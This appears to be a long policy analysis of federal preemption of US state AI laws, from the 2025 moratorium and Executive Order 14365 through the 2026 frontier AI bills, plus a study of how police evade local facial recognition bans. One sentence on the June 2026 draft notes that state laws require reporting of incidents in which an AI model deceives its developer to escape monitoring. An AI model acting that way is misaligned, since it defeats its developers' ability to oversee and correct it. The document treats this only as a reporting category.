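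The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, said the new text was still a blanket ban on state and local AI regulation. It calculated that states that disobeyed probably risked money from the whole $42.5 billion broadband program, not only the $500 million the bill added. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill but failed.

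President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a valid state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. Trump told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of their broadband money. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

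The order also called for draft legislation that would leave certain subjects to the states. One was "State government procurement and use of AI", an exception that would protect a state's decision to bar its own police from using facial recognition.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the other agencies missed their March deadline. By late June the Commerce Department still had no list, which also held up the FCC, according to Jung. Even so, MultiState reported that the possible loss of broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. Most states kept working on AI legislation. Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that legislators came back with narrower bills after governors had blocked broader ones. Connecticut even passed a broad law, which its governor signed although CCIA had asked for a veto (Broadband Breakfast,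 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that offered a partial replacement. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), a law firm's note, lists its main themes as children, energy costs, intellectual property, free speech, education and light regulation, but not frontier safety. The White House advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create an AI regulator. It also asked Congress to preempt unduly burdensome state laws, but to spare some general laws and states' control over their own use of AI. The framework had no legal force. The Great American AI Act, three months later, did include safety duties for the largest developers.

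### Colorado and the courts

The task force's first case concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care that high-risk systems did not discriminate against protected groups. Trump had singled it out in Order 14365 as a law that might force models to "produce false results". xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. In a press release, the department argued on the basis of equal protection rather than preemption. It objected that the law made companies prevent even unintended disparities between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

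On April 27 the court suspended enforcement. Jung counted this as the task force's first victory, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* shows that Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause. The magistrate judge granted it without deciding whether the law was valid.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). But the pause also covers the replacement. Colorado cannot pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the two weeks after the ruling, and xAI need not file that request until the state has finished writing its regulations. No such ruling had appeared on the docket by mid-November. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but it cannot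 explain the whole retreat, because the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal ban on deceiving consumers, took up Colorado's law that summer. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that people expect an AI system to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers its answers toward some other goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with state law. According to an FTC announcement (2026), a law like Colorado's is therefore "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The commission voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on the proposal.

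The FTC's draft partly undercuts the theory by accepting that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about what its model aims to do. A company that adjusts its model for Colorado and clearly discloses this could then obey both laws, so the usual ground for conflict preemption would be missing. Colorado had also revised the law Trump complained about, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

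EPIC (2026) replied that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that ignoring one is more likely to be deceptive. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the commission cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place, and that regulating the accuracy of AI answers would violate the First Amendment. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

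A federal judge in Minnesota has since refused to block a different AI law. The state banned tools that generate realistic nude images of people from clothed ones, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI challenged the ban on free speech grounds days before it took effect. The judge ruled against xAI on September 4, 2026, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision was not based on preemption, and by late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling that federal law displaces a state AI law.

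Even successful lawsuits would remove state laws only one at a time, as Jung points out, so supporters of a single national rule need Congress to act. But the House bill closest to their goal is now being redrafted to leave stronger state laws in force.

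## Intermediate positions: minimum standards, narrow preemption and expiry dates

That redraft would turn a federal ceiling into a floor. Congress can also leave states some role in governing AI by displacing their laws on only a few topics or for only a few years, or by waiting until states have tried several policies and then choosing one for the whole country. Members of Congress used several of these approaches in their 2026 bills on frontier AI, and some changed their minds within months.

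### Buzbee's case for floors

A floor and a ceiling can set the same standard, but William Buzbee, an American law professor, argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that the choice between them matters a great deal over time. A floor lets other institutions act if the federal standard proves too weak, while a ceiling makes the federal decision final.

Buzbee was writing about risks such as pollution and unsafe products. Regulators often set standards for these risks with poor information, and agencies are slow to revise old rules when the facts change. Under a floor, states can tighten the standard in the meantime, and lawsuits under state law may reveal hidden hazards. A ceiling leaves a mistake in place until the federal government corrects it. Companies also have more reason to lobby over a final federal decision, because winning it means they don't have to contest the same issue in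 each state.

The argument deals only with rules that are too weak. A floor doesn't let states go below a federal standard that is too strict, and it leaves overly strict state rules in force. In the earlier example, a federal floor would not have stopped the state with 12 percent of the population from requiring a $2 billion test paid for mostly by people elsewhere. Buzbee's case is therefore strongest where a weak rule could do irreversible damage, and weakest where the main worry is a large state setting costly rules for the whole country.

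### Experiment first, harmonize later

Rose-Ackerman worried that states would wait for one another to experiment. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), the economists Steven Callander and Bård Harstad added that states may also experiment with the wrong policies. Their model has two districts that prefer somewhat different policies. Each decides whether to pay for a trial and which policy to try. Both see whether a trial succeeds, and either can copy a success.

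The country would gain most if both districts tried policies near the middle, because each could then use whatever worked. Left to themselves, the districts choose policies that are further apart. If a district tries something its neighbor likes, the neighbor can save money by copying the result. If it tries something the neighbor dislikes, the neighbor has a reason to run its own trial, which may produce something the first district can copy.

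Now suppose both districts know that the central government will later choose one successful policy and apply it everywhere. Each wants its own policy to be chosen, but a policy that suits only one district is unlikely to be, so both move their policies toward the middle. They also have more reason to run a trial, since a district that doesn't may have its neighbor's policy imposed on it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how local control followed by a national policy can beat both permanent local control and a national policy from the start. A trial costs 2 and has an even chance of working. Each of two states can test either a policy designed for itself, worth 10 to that state and nothing to the other, or a compromise that favors it, worth 9 to that state and 6 to the other. If states keep control, each tests the policy designed for itself. If the central government will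 later choose the working policy with the highest total value, each state does better by testing a compromise.

| System | What gets tested | Expected benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States keep control | Two policies, each made for one state | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| One national policy from the start | One compromise | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| States experiment, then the center harmonizes | Two compromises | 11.25 | 4 | 7.25 |

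The staged system does best because there is a 75 percent chance that at least one compromise works, and a working compromise is worth 15 to the two states together. But a central government that ran both trials would do equally well, so the staged system beats central control only if the central government would settle on one policy too early. The advantage over local control disappears if the states want very different things. If a working compromise were worth 11 in total instead of 15, the staged system would gain at most 4.25, and permanent local control would be better.

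Other assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The theory assumes that only information crosses the border between the two districts, so it leaves out the spillovers from dangerous AI models. It also assumes that the districts can see whether a trial succeeded, but a law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe might show no visible result for years, whether or not it works. Finally, the theory relies on the central government to wait for the results and then choose the policy that is best for everyone, rather than the one the industry prefers.

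American practice so far resembles the staged system in form. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that states had tried a range of approaches to AI, that the most demanding had failed to gain support, and that modest ones close to industry practice had become law. CSIS suggested that these attempts could serve as a blueprint, and Congress has already used them as one. But California's law had been in force for only five months when the Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026, so although the drafters could copy its wording, they had little evidence of its effects.

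### Three years without state rules on development

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act published it as a discussion draft, for comment before they introduced a bill. For three years, it would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model, but not general laws or laws on what happens after a model's release. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy group, called this far narrower than the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which covered AI systems and their use as well as models.

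The draft's preemption was still much broader than its safety rules, which applied to developers of frontier models. The preemption covered state laws on developing *any* model, so a state could have lost a rule about a small model without Congress replacing it. One-to-one preemption would not allow that.

How much state law the draft would have preempted depends on the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption statute. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, placed it between two phrases that courts already know. Some federal statutes preempt any state law "relating to" a subject, which covers laws with only a loose connection to it. The federal law on junk email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so courts look at the state law's wording. Bullock thought courts applying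 the draft's phrase would probably ask whether a state law has the effect of regulating development, however it is worded.

His main precedent was *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could no longer walk, and defended this as a rule about sales. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and any state could otherwise escape preemption by rewriting a production rule as a sales rule. (The later case on tightly confined pigs, which California won, did not involve a preemption statute.)

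On this reading, the draft would probably preempt a state law that a company can obey only by changing how it trains or tests a model, even if the law is written as a regulation of use. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He thought the same of Colorado's replacement AI law and California's rule on training-data summaries. He was unsure about the many state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's, because companies might have to retrain their models to comply.

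Others read the clause more narrowly. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override Illinois's law on frontier models. That is hard to reconcile with the text, and both Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum counted the Illinois law among those most exposed to preemption. Some supporters argued that the draft would preempt only the three state frontier laws. Bullock would have accepted losing those laws in exchange for the federal framework, and he suggested an amendment to make that limit explicit. He considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI, partly because he thinks federal agencies can run complex audits better than states. He still judged that enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good.

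The draft's federal rules were also weaker than the state rules they would have replaced in some ways and stronger in others. For most serious incidents, the draft adopted California's 15-day reporting deadline rather than the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. It also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws cover. But it would have licensed developers' outside auditors, while Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

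The three-year sunset limits the damage if the federal framework turns out badly, gives Congress a date by which to reconsider, and makes preemption easier to accept for people who distrust it. But three years is a long time in AI, and Bullock's biggest concern was the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more dangerous and stricter rules become politically possible. The sunset also reverses Callander and Harstad's sequence by putting the uniform rule first and letting states experiment afterwards.

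### A narrower subject, with no expiry date

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to two House committees. The revised bill kept the June draft's safety provisions and dropped most of the rest.

Section 9 replaced the broad clause on development. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill itself regulates all three, so this is close to one-to-one preemption. A savings clause preserves general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and states'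 rules for their own purchase and use of AI. The last exception would cover a ban on police facial recognition.

The summary is less clear about existing laws. It refers to "new" obligations, which might suggest that existing laws would survive. Yet it also says the clause is aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois, which had all passed by then.

Section 9 covered fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption was permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It also objected that state laws would be preempted immediately, while the private market for verifying developers' safety work would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support part of this second objection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give large developers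 at least a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, and would give the government 180 days just to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Congress could close this gap in timing by delaying preemption until the federal duties take effect.

### The move to floors

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that switched to floor preemption. Targeted News Service, which carries congressional press releases, reported that the full text would follow. Within six months, the bill's preemption had changed from a temporary ceiling on a broad subject to a permanent ceiling on a narrow one, and then to a floor.

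Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. The act would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors published a discussion draft on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

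*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three bills and finds that none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ more in what they would require. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the updated FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. State laws would continue to apply during that delay under a federal floor, whereas a ceiling would leave a gap like the one ARI found in the July bill.

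None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Proposals for ceilings also remain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described negotiations among Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would override state AI laws. In exchange, it would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Thune and Cruz have far more control over what reaches a vote than the sponsors of the House bills do.

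### A floor already in force: live facial recognition in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a minimum standard for police use of live facial recognition. Since February 2025, it has prohibited police from using the technology in public places except to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, or to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency police can begin first and apply within 24 hours.

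Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. Each state can allow all three purposes, some or none. Member states may also adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification. A country can therefore have a complete ban, much as San Francisco does, but cannot let its police scan crowds for shoplifters.

For most AI products, the AI Act takes the opposite approach. It generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on the development, sale and use of AI systems unless the Act allows them, because one of its main purposes is to let companies sell the same system throughout the EU. The Act thus sets a ceiling for products that cross borders and a floor for policing, whose effects are mostly local, a division roughly in line with Oates's principle.

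### One state rule under each design

Suppose a state bars developers from releasing a frontier model there until an independent laboratory has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Design | Does the rule survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No, for three years | Testing before release counts as development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably not | The bill reserves outside verification of catastrophic risk to federal law |
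| Updated FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Probably | States may be stricter |
| Callander and Harstad's staged system | Yes, until the center harmonizes | States experiment first |
| EU AI Act, if a member state adopted the rule | Almost certainly not | The Act allows stricter national law on police biometrics, but not on general AI models |

The June draft defines development to include "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets safety thresholds, so it would block the state's testing rule for three years. The state could try to rewrite the rule as a ban on selling untested models, but if Bullock is right about *National Meat*, a court would still treat it as a rule about development. When the three years ended, a state that already had the rule could probably enforce it again. A state without one would have to wait until then to pass it.

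The July bill would make it difficult for the state's lawyers to argue that testing a model is different from auditing a company. To get a license to verify developers' work, an organization must say which benchmarks and methods it will use, and the government must find them adequate to keep the models it assesses within an acceptable level of risk. A state test for biological weapons would assess much the same thing. The state's rule could survive if the laboratory instead checked whether a chatbot encouraged children to harm themselves, because the exception for laws protecting minors would probably apply.

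The July bill would also leave some developers with less outside scrutiny than the state wanted. It requires annual audits only of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It requires continuing assessment by a licensed verifier only for developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A newer company could train a frontier model and still fall below both thresholds. It would have to submit transparency and incident reports to the federal government, but it would not need an outside review, and the state could not require one.

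The state rule is most likely to survive a federal law that sets only a floor, but it could still be preempted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags, the Supreme Court held that a savings clause does not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. For example, a federal security rule could let developers share unreleased models only with federally licensed laboratories, while the state required them to use an unlicensed one. No developer could obey both rules, so the state rule would be preempted even though Congress had invited states to go further.

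### Who decides that a law is more protective

Minimum standards work most easily when everyone can rank the rules by strictness. A pollution limit of five parts per million is stricter than a limit of ten. The European minimum standard is nearly as simple, because a country that permits two of the three police uses is stricter than one that permits all three.

Safety procedures for AI are harder to rank. The state testing rule adds a check before release, but it also gives more people access to an unreleased model, which makes theft more likely. Requiring developers to publish their full test results would help outside experts find mistakes, but it might also help attackers. A shorter reporting deadline could lead to hurried reports that mislead the officials who have to respond. A company challenging any of these requirements could argue that the law weakens safety and therefore falls below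 the floor.

A state law may also be stricter than federal law in one part and weaker in another. Suppose federal law requires incident reports within 15 days and an audit every year, while a state requires reports within 72 hours and an audit every two years. A court that judged the state law as a whole would have to decide whether fast reports matter more than frequent audits. Comparing the two laws clause by clause, as federal health privacy rules do, avoids that judgment. A company would then have to report within 72 hours and have an audit every year. This gives the public the stricter version of each duty, but it can produce a combination that neither legislature chose.

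Congress could leave these decisions to the courts, which are less exposed to political pressure than an agency but are slow. Companies might then spend years unsure which law applied, and much would depend on whether the state could enforce its law during the case. Congress could instead give them to a federal agency, as it did in 1999 for financial privacy, where a state law survives if a federal regulator determines that it gives people greater protection. Chemicals law goes further, because whether some state restrictions survive depends on what the federal agency has done about the same substance.

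An agency can decide faster and knows the subject better, but whoever controls it could turn the minimum standard into a maximum by finding that no state law is more protective. For frontier AI, the Commerce Department would be the obvious choice, since all three current proposals would put their regulator there. President Trump ordered the same department to draw up a list of "onerous" state AI laws.

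A federal statute could avoid the comparison by preempting a state law only if a company could not obey both it and the federal law. Courts are used to answering that question, and a state would not have to prove that its rule improved safety. However, useless or even harmful state rules could survive under this test along with good ones.

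## Do facial recognition bans stop police from using it?

Bans may not stop police from using facial recognition, although the precautionary case for them assumes that they do. Officers can ask a neighboring department to run a search, accept alerts from a private camera network, or switch to software that tracks people by their clothes. A ban's own exceptions allow some of these workarounds, while others violate the ban. Federal agents don't need a workaround because city bans cannot bind them.

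By 2024, 21 cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police from using facial recognition, according to a trade group's count cited in The Washington Post (MacMillan, 2024). Good evidence of what officers did afterwards exists for only a handful of these places.

### Exceptions in the text

The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* looked at 17 local bans in 2021. In six of the cities, officials said police could still get facial recognition results from someone else.

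Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government entity operates. Council member Ricky Burgess voted for the ordinance under protest, telling his colleagues that Pittsburgh was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and that the bill was "simply for window dressing". A police spokesperson later told the Post that the department did not use the technology. Boston, Madison and Alameda adopted similar exemptions. An Alameda official said the city would not pay for the software or directly seek it, but that the software could be useful if the FBI helped with a crime spree.

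The cities also disagreed about whether police could use facial recognition results from businesses. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept results from other agencies but not from businesses. In neighboring Northampton, the police chief thought the department could accept both. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the chief had misread the ban, which forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time.

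Some supporters of bans defend some leniency toward police use of tips that may have come from face searches. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police often cannot tell whether a tip began with a face search, and worried that officers would ignore a rule against using any such information. Crockford thought only a federal restriction would solve the problem. Minneapolis chose a stricter rule. Its 2021 ban prohibits city police from using a partner agency's system or asking the partner to run a search for them, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*.

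The Markup's finding covers what officials believed the law allowed, but not how often police in the six cities used the exceptions. A ban without exceptions does not guarantee compliance either, as the cases of San Francisco and Austin show.

### Asking another agency

San Francisco's ban forbids police to ask another agency for a facial recognition search, but officers did so at least five times. In 2020 and 2021, two officers asked a fusion center, an office where several levels of government share intelligence, to help identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. One of them also asked police in neighboring Daly City to identify a stabbing suspect. None of the searches produced a match.

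The requests came to light because the ordinance requires the department to report each year on its use of surveillance technology. The police listed the five cases in a report to the city's supervisors, and Secure Justice, a watchdog group, shared it with the Post. A department spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. Internal investigators examined all five cases. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone.

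Police can also receive a facial recognition match without requesting a search. In 2020, San Francisco police circulated a bulletin with a photo of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center outside the city's control, ran the photo through facial recognition software and sent back a name. The police said that they had not asked for the search and that several officers had already recognized the man. But the center's director told The Markup that it ran a face search whenever it received an identification request. City officials insisted that the ban prevented police from using the result, and the department said it would not be able to use such identifications in future.

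Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney from 2020 to 2022, believes that police commonly sent out bulletins knowing that other agencies might search the photos. The police department called his claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Their accounts are hard to test because an innocent bulletin and a disguised request look the same. The city's ordinance excuses unsolicited results, so an officer's intention can decide whether the search was legal.

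Austin, Texas, passed its ban in June 2020 as part of a resolution on policing after the murder of George Floyd. Like San Francisco's, it prohibited the technology and "information obtained" from it. The city manager could approve exceptions for imminent threats. But Austin detectives discovered that police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north, subscribed to Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against billions of images taken from social media and other websites.

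Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked Leander police for searches at least six times. At least seven more times, Leander police sent results though it was unclear whether anyone in Austin had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and he became known in the Austin department. A detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him as someone who could do facial recognition. Clearview forbids customers from sharing access and had begun to restrict exports of results, but the officer could still paste images into an email.

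Some of these searches seem to have worked, unlike San Francisco's requests. One Austin officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man in them with aggravated assault. A search identified another man as a suspect in an armed robbery. He said he was innocent and asked why police did not have to follow the law.

The Post found the searches through public records requests and confidential sources. Austin's police department said that no department or city official had authorized them, and it opened an investigation. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that the city said it had been unaware of the complaint. If the department is right that no official approved the searches, nobody had used the lawful route of asking the city manager.

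### A private network in New Orleans

New Orleans had a ban from 2020 to 2022, when the council replaced it with a rule that let police use facial recognition to investigate violent crime. The new ordinance still barred them from using it as a "surveillance tool". It also required police to log every use for review, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions*. But officers soon had access to live facial recognition across much of the city through a private nonprofit called Project NOLA.

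Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. It collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property, and in 2022 he added live facial recognition. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reported in December 2025 that about 200 cameras could compare passing faces with a "hot list" of about 250 people. Some are wanted by law enforcement. Lagarde added others on his own initiative because he thought they were involved in serious crime.

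The arrangement needed no contract with the city. Lagarde took names from police press releases and social media posts, and individual officers downloaded an app that alerted them to possible matches, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*. Officers used the alerts for at least two years to help make dozens of arrests, but did not tell the people they arrested about them. In *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for EPIC, Agaro (2025) called this a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance, which allowed searches in specific cases but not live scanning.

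The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, while the Post was asking about them, shortly before it published its investigation. She said they might violate the ordinance, but she still wanted the city to run a live system of its own. Lagarde told Axios in May that city officers were "regrettably" no longer getting the alerts, although state police and federal agencies still were.

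Project NOLA continued to help police after the pause. When ten inmates escaped from the city's jail in May, state police sent their details to Project NOLA. Its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter in less than ten minutes, and police arrested one. Kirkpatrick said the department had used the technology that day to identify an escapee. In December, Lagarde told NPR that Project NOLA was still sending city police "unsolicited" tips, because it kept track of the people they were looking for.

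City officers were also still sending Lagarde photos of people they wanted him to find as late as November 2025, according to emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained under public records law. Stanley (2026) reported on the emails for the ACLU in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. In one November email, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Wollenweber said the records contained no order telling officers to stop.

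Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, saying that sending photos to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. That reading would make the ordinance nearly worthless, since police could avoid any restriction by having someone else run the search. Stanley presumes the practice continued into 2026 but acknowledges there is no proof, because the department has released no records after November.

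Council members had meanwhile drafted an ordinance to authorize the practice but withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The city did not legalize the network, but it also did not effectively stop its police from using it.

A private intermediary creates problems that a neighboring police department does not. People walking past the cameras cannot opt out, and public records laws do not normally cover a private nonprofit. Lagarde argues that his system is more accountable than a public one because the camera owners are volunteers and can unplug their cameras. Wollenweber found shared passwords and videos of suspects in publicly accessible online folders. He also said that staff had added associates of apparent gang members to the hot list after finding their pictures on social media. The law professor Ryan Calo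 worries that police could use such an arrangement to escape the constitutional limits on continuous tracking, which bind the government but not private citizens.

### Federal agents in cities with bans

Immigration agents now scan faces on American streets with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which the public first learned of in June 2025. An agent points the phone at someone, and the app compares the photo with government records. If it finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search for those instead. The app draws on databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

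People cannot refuse a scan by ICE's facial recognition app, and agents may scan citizens as well as immigrants. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) keeps the photos for 15 years, even if they match nobody in its records. These details come from an internal privacy document summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. By January 2026, agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit cited in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*.

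Minneapolis shows how little a city ban can do about federal agents' use of facial recognition. The ban prohibits city police even from asking the county sheriff to run a search. Yet Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used both Mobile Fortify and Clearview AI in Minnesota, according to three current and former Department of Homeland Security officials cited in The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are*. Agents in Minneapolis used their surveillance tools to identify undocumented immigrants and to track citizens who protested. None of this means that Minneapolis police broke the ban, but residents who supported it so they could walk through the city without a face scan did not get that protection.

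The legal challenges so far do not depend on local bans. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on January 12, 2026, over a wide range of immigration enforcement practices, including use of the app. They argue that the federal operation violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, and that Congress had not authorized it. The judge heard arguments in September and scheduled a ruling on the government's motion to dismiss for November 17, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. In Oregon, a judge found that immigration agents had unlawfully arrested farm workers without warrants. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that agents had scanned one worker's face and found no match, but the ruling concerned the arrests, not the app.

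Oversight inside the federal government has also been limited. DHS removed its department-wide limits on facial recognition before it approved the app, according to records WIRED reviewed. In February 2026, the DHS Office of Inspector General announced an audit of how the department collects, shares and protects biometric data.

Local police could also get the federal app. ICE can deputize local officers for immigration work under 287(g) agreements. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that Customs and Border Protection had launched an app for these officers. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported on a DHS document with plans to give local police the technology that federal immigration agents use. More than 1,000 state and local agencies could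 be eligible.

A San Francisco officer who used the app on city duty would probably break the ban. It is harder to say which law governs a deputized officer, but a city can avoid that question by not signing an agreement to have its officers deputized. The city may lose that option if its state requires cooperation with immigration enforcement.

### Tracking people without their faces

Police can also use software that tracks a person across footage from different cameras by a combination of features, such as clothing, build, hair or a bag. It may reconstruct the person's route without identifying their face. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that one such product, Veritone's Track, had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities.

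Project NOLA can track clothing, cars and bicycles as well as faces, according to Agaro. One New Orleans officer asked it for video from before a robbery that showed the suspect wearing a particular beige bag. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* reports that the draft ordinance that council members later withdrew would have authorized "characteristic tracking" along with facial recognition.

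A ban like San Francisco's, which covers only technology that analyzes faces, would not cover software that matches only a red jacket and a backpack. San Francisco's police would still need the supervisors to approve a policy for that software under the city's wider surveillance ordinance. Police in a city that passed a ban without such an ordinance would not need that approval.

Still, this workaround has the least evidence behind it. Hundreds of customers have bought the product, but that does not show that police in a city with a ban bought it to replace facial recognition, and no public case is as well documented as Austin's. The product is also less powerful than facial recognition. Police can use a jacket to link two videos, but they cannot get a name from it, and the suspect can take it off.

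### How much searching continues

The disclosed requests are a minimum, because police rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, even where it is legal. Miami police, for example, used face searches to help arrest protesters but wrote only that they had used "investigative means". Police also treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence, so prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant about it.

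But the numbers in San Francisco and Austin could also be small because their bans cut use sharply. To judge that, we need to know how many searches police make without a ban. New York's police department reports that it received 9,850 search requests in 2019. Minneapolis police used the county sheriff's system 237 times in the five years before their ban. The table adjusts for population, using the 2020 census.

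| City | Legal position | Known requests or searches | Rate per 100,000 residents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No ban | 9,850 in 2019 | 112 |
| Minneapolis | Before its ban | 237 in five years | 11 |
| Austin | Under a ban | At least 13 in about 20 months | 0.8 |
| San Francisco | Under a ban | At least 5 in about four years | 0.1 |

At the old Minneapolis rate, San Francisco police would have made about 385 requests in four years, but only five are known. Austin police would have made about 177 in 20 months, but only 13 are known. At New York's rate, each city's police would have made around 1,000 requests a year. Hiding so many requests would be difficult, since many officers, neighboring agencies and prosecutors would have to keep quiet.

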